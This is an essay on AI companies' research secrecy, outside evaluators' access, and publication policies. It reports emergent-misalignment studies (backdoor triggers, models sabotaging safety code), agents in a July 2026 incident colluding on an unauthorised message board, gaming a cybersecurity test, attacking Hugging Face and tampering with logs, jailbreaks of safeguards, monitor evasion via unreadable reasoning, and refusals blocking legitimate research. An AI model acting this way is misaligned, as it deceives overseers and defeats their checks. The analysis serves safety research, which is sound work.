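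### Tighter rules on publication

Google researchers invented the Transformer and published it in 2017, and every major rival built on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much less willing to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

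Other outlets repeated the story, but all of them relied on the same article. DeepMind told the newspaper that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish, so the rules almost certainly changed. Nobody outside the company knows how many papers the new rules have blocked.

Which papers a company withholds may matter more for alignment than how long it delays publication, because alignment researchers would particularly want to read about what goes wrong. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

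The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Researchers at the data firm Zeki suggested that tighter publication rules had weakened one of the lab's main attractions (Fortune, 2026). But of the people who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those companies keep many secrets too, so most of the people who left probably weren't looking for the freedom to publish.

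Companies also keep some safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. A former OpenAI engineer wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, says it publishes most of its research on catastrophic risks, though he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback, by his own account. Steven Adler, who used to work there, says he met such pushback on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said teams there are fairly free to decide whether to publish, and weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

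That effort probably explains a lot of the silence, since staff who have just fixed a problem would often rather start on the next one than spend weeks writing a paper. But the post also suggests less innocent motives. A company that finds a reliable way to stop reward hacking has a more useful product than its rivals and may not want to give the method away. It may also keep quiet about a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why it wasn't using it. The post compares this with self-driving cars, where researchers who interviewed people in the industry found that companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. For AI companies, the only evidence so far is a few people's recollections.

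### Whether secrecy makes outside work useless

In 2023 an alignment researcher argued that most of what independent safety researchers could do had become ineffective because leading companies had stopped publishing. He said outsiders may study models that differ in important ways from the ones companies are building, so their results may not apply to those. He added that outsiders may spend months on a question a company's own safety team has already answered.

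His example of the first problem was a 2022 Anthropic experiment. The researchers changed one mathematical function in a Transformer, and the share of its neurons that people could easily interpret rose from 35% to 60%. If such a small change matters that much, a new architecture could matter far more. He also gave the opposing argument that researchers can still learn plenty from small models, and that most details of architecture may make no difference to interpretability.

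The second problem wastes only some of the effort, because an answer is more trustworthy when an independent team also reaches it. So his conclusion depends mainly on how well results carry over from the models outsiders can study to the ones they can't.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about systems that companies haven't told anyone about. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the gap to grow as companies approach AGI, by which he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He thinks their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He also expects the secret to be easier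 to keep, because AI will do much of the research and companies will need fewer staff.

Kokotajlo argues that if only a few dozen people know about the system, only they can check whether it is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He expects some of the possible fixes to be slow and expensive, and the people deciding to want to believe they have not been reckless. In his view, most alignment mistakes can be fixed once somebody notices them, but a few would lead the system to hide the problem or resist correction. One of those could be catastrophic in a system that people already trust with important work. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its owners believe is aligned.

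Even if they happened to get alignment right, he would still worry, because a handful of people would control something that could help them seize power.

He used to think openness would make things worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he decided that companies would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

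He proposes limited disclosure. Companies would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached an agreed score on certain tests, companies would regularly publish their internal models' best results. They would also publish a safety case, meaning a written argument for why the system isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, but not to the models' parameters.

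Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models. The upper part of that range requires a lot of commitment from the outsiders. If 40 insiders each work 40 hours a week, the 10,000 outsiders would add about six times the insiders' hours by working one hour a week each, or 50 times by working eight. But even a few outsiders can spot an error that everyone inside has made.

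### What rivals would learn

Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner under his plan, though he thinks companies and officials exaggerate this harm. A sympathetic reader objected that Kokotajlo had considered foreign spies but not other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other nearly as well. Published scores would show these companies which research directions were working and help them raise money. Access to a model would also let them distil it, which means training a cheaper model to imitate its answers.

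OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gives the objection some support. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 and showed that it did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The company gave few details of the method and hid the full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results on many tests. DeepSeek may have learned from the announcement where to put its effort. But it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, so it was already working in that direction.

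A safety case can sometimes reveal details of a model's design, though Kokotajlo expects it to reveal little because arguments about safety don't help anyone build a better model. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have explained honestly how far monitors can rely on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought without mentioning recurrent depth, the design feature that safety experts feared other companies would copy.

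Another participant replied that the objection explains why no company would volunteer to do this alone, but isn't a reason against requiring all of them to do it. Whether secrecy improves safety then depends largely on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. He also thought that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because no credible source has confirmed it.

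The first reader found this fairly persuasive but worried that a disclosure rule would burden careful companies the most, since the companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety most seriously. He was less worried about misuse by the outside researchers, and thought people could check for it by reading about one conversation in a thousand. If 10,000 researchers each had 100 conversations a month, a small team could manage the 1,000 it would need to read each month.

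### Emergent misalignment

One of the more surprising alignment results of recent years came from researchers with no inside knowledge of the model they studied. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a service that OpenAI sells to any customer. The customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains a copy of its model on them. The customer can use the new model but never sees its parameters.

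The team uploaded 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with some code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the resulting version of GPT-4o questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a set of eight such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions.

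To test whether the insecure code itself was responsible, the team trained a second copy on secure code, and the misalignment disappeared. They trained a third copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become misaligned either. The original model seems to have become misaligned because its training data showed the assistant harming users who hadn't asked for insecure code.

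They also trained a copy to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

None of this required construction knowledge, but the team couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what had changed. OpenAI's researchers had that access, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activity before and after such training. The researchers found a pattern that became more active in the misaligned models and that, in ordinary text, was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's behaviour. They also repaired a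 misaligned model by training it on about 120 examples of good behaviour.

Outsiders came close to the same explanation using open-weight models. At about the same time, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In a larger open model, they found a single direction in the internal activations that could switch much of the misalignment on or off. Some of the team worked at Google DeepMind, but anyone could download the models they used.

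OpenAI's team also showed that reinforcement learning could cause the same problem in a reasoning model if it rewarded bad answers. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research studied this in some of the programming environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models. Once a model had learned to cheat in them, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers greatly reduced this misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment had suggested this remedy, because the model in it also had permission to do something bad and didn't start misbehaving in general.

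Outside researchers discovered the problem by accident and did much of the work of explaining it. Researchers inside AI companies showed that it could arise in something close to real training. But we can't infer from one accidental discovery how many similar problems outsiders have missed because they couldn't see how companies train their models.

### What open-weight models can stand in for

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. That is a short delay for researchers studying how language models work in general. They can inspect all of an open-weight model's weights and activations, retrain it as often as they like, and give critics the exact same model. The company that made it can't withdraw their copy during an experiment. For interpretability research, this access can be more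 useful than paid access to a stronger model whose internals are hidden.

Downloading a model reveals little about how its developer trained it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their models' parameters, but they scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. A researcher who catches one of their models cheating can examine its parameters but can't trace the cheating to a training task. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, also release their data and training code, but their models are less capable.

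The four-month gap is also only to the best closed models that companies have released. If those models are three to six months behind what companies use internally, an outsider with an open-weight model is seven to ten months behind insiders. Outsiders will be the last to have access to anything that first appears in the most capable systems, such as skill at hiding misbehaviour from a monitor.

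Open-weight models can sometimes stand in for secret designs too. In February 2025 a group of mostly academic researchers released a small model with recurrent depth, so anyone could have started testing monitors on that design a year and a half before OpenAI released Astra. But few people had reason to prioritize this, because nobody outside OpenAI knew that the technique was about to appear in a leading model.

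### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Nobody could have found out why by studying an open-weight model. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

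The investigators could study the agents' reasoning and messages there. They learned that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on every task in the test. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned this motive from its own records of the break-in.

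OpenAI chose the period the investigators would cover, 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It could also redact their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark in the text. One reader criticized OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

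An account of what the agents did and thought also does not explain why training produced such agents. The Decoder reports that METR has since proposed letting outside experts who investigate serious incidents run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers faked results, escaped from tests or acted against their users' wishes.

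METR had more regular access earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of the non-public evidence it could publish. The public still learned more than it otherwise would have.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

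Companies may soon gain another advantage from unreleased models that can do alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher. Claude's task was to find training methods that would correct ten common failures in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, without making those models less capable.

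Claude found fixes for all ten, according to Anthropic. The best ones also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models more than four times as large as the ones it had practised on. For deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if the original model had been honest in 60% of test cases, Claude's method would have raised that to 94% and the humans' to 68%.

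The comparison makes Claude look better than it should if the human researchers had less opportunity to test and revise their ideas, since Claude reached its result through repeated testing. The task also suited Claude because every failure had a benchmark that showed whether a fix was working. Nobody has a benchmark like that for goals a model is deliberately hiding. But Claude did well at fixing measurable failures, which is a substantial part of practical alignment work.

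Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies already do a growing share of safety research. Automated researchers could speed up this shift. An outsider could try to repeat Anthropic's study by paying for Claude and using an open-weight model as the subject. But they would be limited to the version of Claude on sale, while Anthropic could use a better one.

Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, argues that closing the gap in model access between AI companies and outsiders should be a top priority for outside safety researchers. Companies may keep their best models to themselves or release them months late. They may add safeguards that block legitimate research. Outsiders may also be unable to afford enough use of a model, or to retrain it for their own purposes. Nardo expects the first two causes to matter most.

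A fixed delay does more damage when AI is improving faster. Nardo illustrates this with figures from a model that forecasts how much AI might speed up software research. The insiders' advantage is the speed-up from the best internal AI model divided by the speed-up from an older one.

| Date in the forecast | Insiders' advantage if outsiders are 3 months behind | If 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
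| June 2028 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 9 times | 25 times |
| May 2029 | 20 times | 189 times |

These figures are speculative. Nardo marks the older models' speed-ups for 2028 as uncertain and warns that the figures probably overstate the gap, because outsiders will often work on things that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software. But whatever the exact numbers, if AI progress speeds up, a delay that hardly mattered in 2025 could leave outsiders unable to keep up.

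Nardo hadn't heard of refusals getting in the way of safety research, but several readers gave examples. One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for their team's work on controlling untrusted AI systems. Another found that Anthropic's Fable model blocked requests about pretraining even when they concerned toy models, though a third had used it for similar work all day without trouble. An employee of METR said that having only the safeguarded version would make it much harder to measure how well the model could do AI research, but that METR hadn't said publicly what access it had. A couple of readers were dismayed that evaluators might be unable to discuss what access they had.

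Another reader thought the argument should also worry safety researchers inside the companies. Only one company can be in the lead, so most of these researchers will be outsiders to it when it matters most. Those at the leading company could also lose access if it restricts its best model to a small group of staff. This reader added that using a model to do research requires a different kind of access from studying the model itself. Someone who wants help writing code only needs the model to answer questions, but finding out whether it has hidden goals requires retraining it and examining its internals. Offering every outsider a company's best chatbot would therefore do very little for those who want to study the model.

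## Ways to discuss capabilities without publishing

Many alignment researchers choose not to discuss capabilities, but they could talk to each other more if they had a safe enough way. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* suggests four ways to do this. Employees of AI companies have signed contracts that forbid them from sharing what they know, so outsiders can learn it only through arrangements with the companies.

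### Four remedies from LessWrong

The simplest remedy is to run experiments and not publish them. Someone with an idea for cheaper training can try it on a small model and tell a few friends, or nobody. This takes time and computing power, but it lets people test improvement knowledge and pick up some construction knowledge. However, a small experiment can mislead them, as one might have misled Ana.

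The post also recommends groups whose members trust each other not to leak. It gives MIRI as an existing example and suggests another for people who forecast when AGI will arrive. Members could discuss all four kinds of capability knowledge. Forecasts might benefit most, because nobody can check them with a quick experiment.

Beren Millidge, who turned against secrecy after seeing it in practice, doubts that such groups would help much because he expects them to become overloaded with requests to judge whether ideas are dangerous. If 300 outsiders each sent in two ideas a month, and each idea took two hours to judge properly, the work would take 1,200 hours a month, enough to occupy seven or eight people full time.

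He also thinks that most insights will come from people outside the group, because nobody can tell early on who will matter to a field. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his first great papers. If professors at a few elite universities had shared new physics only with each other, he would have had little to build on.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion replied that solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of research, and that small groups can complete large projects, such as game engines. But game engine developers can draw on decades of published work and see whether the result runs. The reply is more convincing for a late stage of alignment, when researchers know what to build, as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

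The LessWrong post anticipates part of Millidge's objection. It proposes that a group publish an email address for capability ideas, since most of them come from outside any one group. To keep cranks away, senders would have to include a working demonstration, and a panel would forward anything significant. This could collect improvement knowledge, but hardly any forecast knowledge, because nobody can demonstrate an opinion about what will lead to AGI. Senders would also learn very little. Ana could send in a demonstration that works on a small model and never hear that the trick fails on large ones. If the panel wrote back, it would reveal what the group knows. Working code is also more useful to a rival than a vague idea, so a leak from the panel would do more harm than most conversations.

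The last suggestion is to let LessWrong authors hide a post from anyone who isn't logged in or whose karma (a score based on other users' votes) is too low. This protects very little, since anyone can register and some employees of AI companies probably have plenty of karma. But it may be enough for what users hold back out of fear of drawing attention, such as praise for a published paper or a guess about what AGI will need. A high karma threshold would exclude newcomers, who have the most to learn.

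### Deciding what to withhold

Researchers using any of these remedies still have to decide which ideas need them. In 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for a shared publication policy. As far as she knew, organisations with publishing rules didn't share them or coordinate. She wanted criteria for what to publish and advice on how to handle the rest, such as whom to show it to and which experiments to run in secret.

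As a starting point, she suggested judging a result by how much progress it makes towards something AGI still lacks, how practical it is, and how surprising it is. But she saw that a good list of what AGI lacks is forecast knowledge and might itself be dangerous, while a secret policy would be hard to debate.

One reader proposed a rule for small contributions, which was to publish a result if its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is better than that of other research. Suppose the rest of the world produces 10 units of alignment for every 100 of capabilities. A result worth 1.5 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities passes, because 0.15 is more than 0.10. Kosoy pointed out that researchers whose other results are much better should be stricter. If their own work raises the world's ratio to 0.20, publishing this result would lower it, so a result can be better than average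 and still not be worth publishing. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure progress in such units.

Another reader noted that published work can remain little known, since many AI papers get about five citations. A researcher could publish under a pseudonym, or publish normally and not advertise the paper. Interested people could then find it and criticise it. But software that compares writing styles might later expose a pseudonymous author, and obviously trying to hide something attracts attention. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and many people concluded that the article must be at least partly right.

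Two years after Kosoy's post, Conjecture published its own rules, partly so that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely. The rules class every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with particular groups, such as another alignment organisation. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to everything and sets each project's level with its leader. When the rules were published, the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive.

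Conjecture keeps the lists short because a secret is more likely to leak as more people know it. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

Conjecture's rules make it easy to start a secret project and hard to end the secrecy. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Before a private project becomes public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. One overcautious member can block publication, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Conjecture also applies secrecy to whole projects rather than single insights, which is easier to manage but hides harmless work as well.

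Under Conjecture's rule, staff who don't need to know about secret projects ideally wouldn't even know how many there are. In Davis's die example, the visitor could correct for missing reports only because he knew the total number of rolls. Staff who don't know the number of secret projects can't make the same correction.

One reader noticed that the policy is mostly procedure. It gives five examples of what is dangerous, such as code that trains networks faster, and otherwise leaves the coordinator and project leaders to decide.

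Millidge offers criteria for that judgement. He would let people call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that:

- it advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
- it works on real systems at scale;
- the machine learning community doesn't already know it;
- it is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

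Under these criteria, alignment researchers would release nearly everything they now keep to themselves, as he intends. But few people outside a large company can test an idea at scale, so an independent researcher with a real breakthrough would rarely have the evidence to justify keeping it secret. The last criterion also rules out secrecy for insights that help both alignment and capabilities, which Soares worries about most.

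Steven Byrnes would consider the speaker, the audience and the setting as well as the idea when deciding whether to discuss it. Since few people have much influence on AI developers, this would leave most people free to talk, especially about forecasts. But speakers have to judge their own influence, and they can't control who repeats what they say.

### Confidential reports and controlled access

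None of these rules requires a company to disclose anything. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report regularly and in confidence. Reports on test results, accidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that submit reports themselves. Only governments would learn how models are built and improved, through reports on architecture, computing power, data, reward functions and training techniques.

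Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap, because an alignment technique can be both a safeguard and part of what makes a model capable. The scheme also needs officials who can understand the reports, protect them from spies and act on them. If they can't, developers will have created another way for secrets to leak without making anyone safer.

Under structured access, outsiders work with a model but don't get a copy. They might send it prompts, retrain it through the developer's service, or measure its internal activity on the developer's computers. They learn how well the model performs and, if the developer also shares documents, something about how it was built. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements for this kind of access with the US and British government institutes that test AI, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

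Voluntary access can be inadequate when testers need it most. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a prompt that got around its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

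People who get access also have to keep quiet about it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff call an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows which model it is, and only the people evaluating it can see what it writes. Outside official statements, staff should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something counts as a slip, because it helps people work out what METR does have access to.

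METR needs rules like these to keep companies' trust, but they also prevent its staff from telling friends in alignment research what capabilities are coming. Access increases the number of people who know about a model much more than the number who can discuss it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

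Anthropic had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2025 it gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR also got written answers and interviewed key employees. After comparing the full report with the public one, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

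The limits on sharing architectural details with evaluators could matter a lot. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team also can't share its work with other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects.

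Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm it already does business with, for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Each has a narrow task:

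- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

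The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff, and aren't asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

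Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the paper about monitoring chains of thought. They told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who saw colleagues fired will probably hesitate to volunteer information.

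It is too early to judge the long-term arrangements, but shorter visits have been useful. METR's *Updates* records that two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March with a similar result, even though both companies had strong reasons to find such weaknesses themselves.

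### Who would find out about a secret method

Suppose a developer finds that rewarding its model during training for solving problems in as few words as possible makes it much cheaper to run. The model starts to reason in a shorthand that people can't follow, and monitors that used to catch 90% of its cheating now catch 50%. The developer tells nobody about the training method or its effect on monitoring.

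| Arrangement | Who learns the method | Who learns that monitoring got worse |
|---|---|---|
| The four LessWrong remedies | Outsiders who rediscover it, and anyone they tell | The same people, if they test for it |
| Conjecture's rules | People on the project's list | The same people, unless they agree to tell others |
| Millidge's criteria | Everyone | Everyone |
| Structured access to the model | Nobody new | Approved researchers who test for it |
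| Confidential reporting | Governments | Governments, other reporting developers and independent experts |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's six employees | Probably the public, if METR publishes it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo's team, unless OpenAI withholds it | Possibly the public, after redactions |

The LessWrong remedies help least here, because the engineers who know about the method aren't free to take part. The remedies would help more if an outsider had the same idea, tried it on an open-weight model and warned people who design monitors. By Byrnes's reasoning, an unknown researcher could probably do this fairly safely, but if the developer announced the method, every rival would learn that it works at scale.

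Under Millidge's criteria, the developer shouldn't keep the method secret. It is new, powerful and tested at scale, but it clearly has implications for safety, so it fails the last criterion for secrecy. Publishing it would warn people who design monitors, but it would also give rivals a cheaper way to run models that are harder to oversee.

Confidential reporting avoids most of this by separating the method from its effect. But a rival that reads about a sudden drop from 90% to 50% may still guess that the developer has changed its training and start looking for the reason.

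Whether embedded evaluators would learn of the method depends on what their access covers, which has little to do with safety. METR's team at Anthropic could find out about it because the team can see how models were trained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If the same drop came from a new architecture, such as the recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, the team might see the drop but would need Anthropic's permission to learn the cause. At OpenAI, METR would find the method only if it was used in the one training run METR is examining. Apollo is better placed, because one of its tasks is to check whether a model's reasoning would give the model away.

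Outside researchers would know from the last column alone that existing monitors were becoming unreliable. They could then train an open-weight model to reason tersely and look for monitors that still work on it. But they would need the method itself, or help from someone who has seen it, to know whether their model had learned the same kind of shorthand and to look for a way to keep the savings without making the reasoning unreadable.
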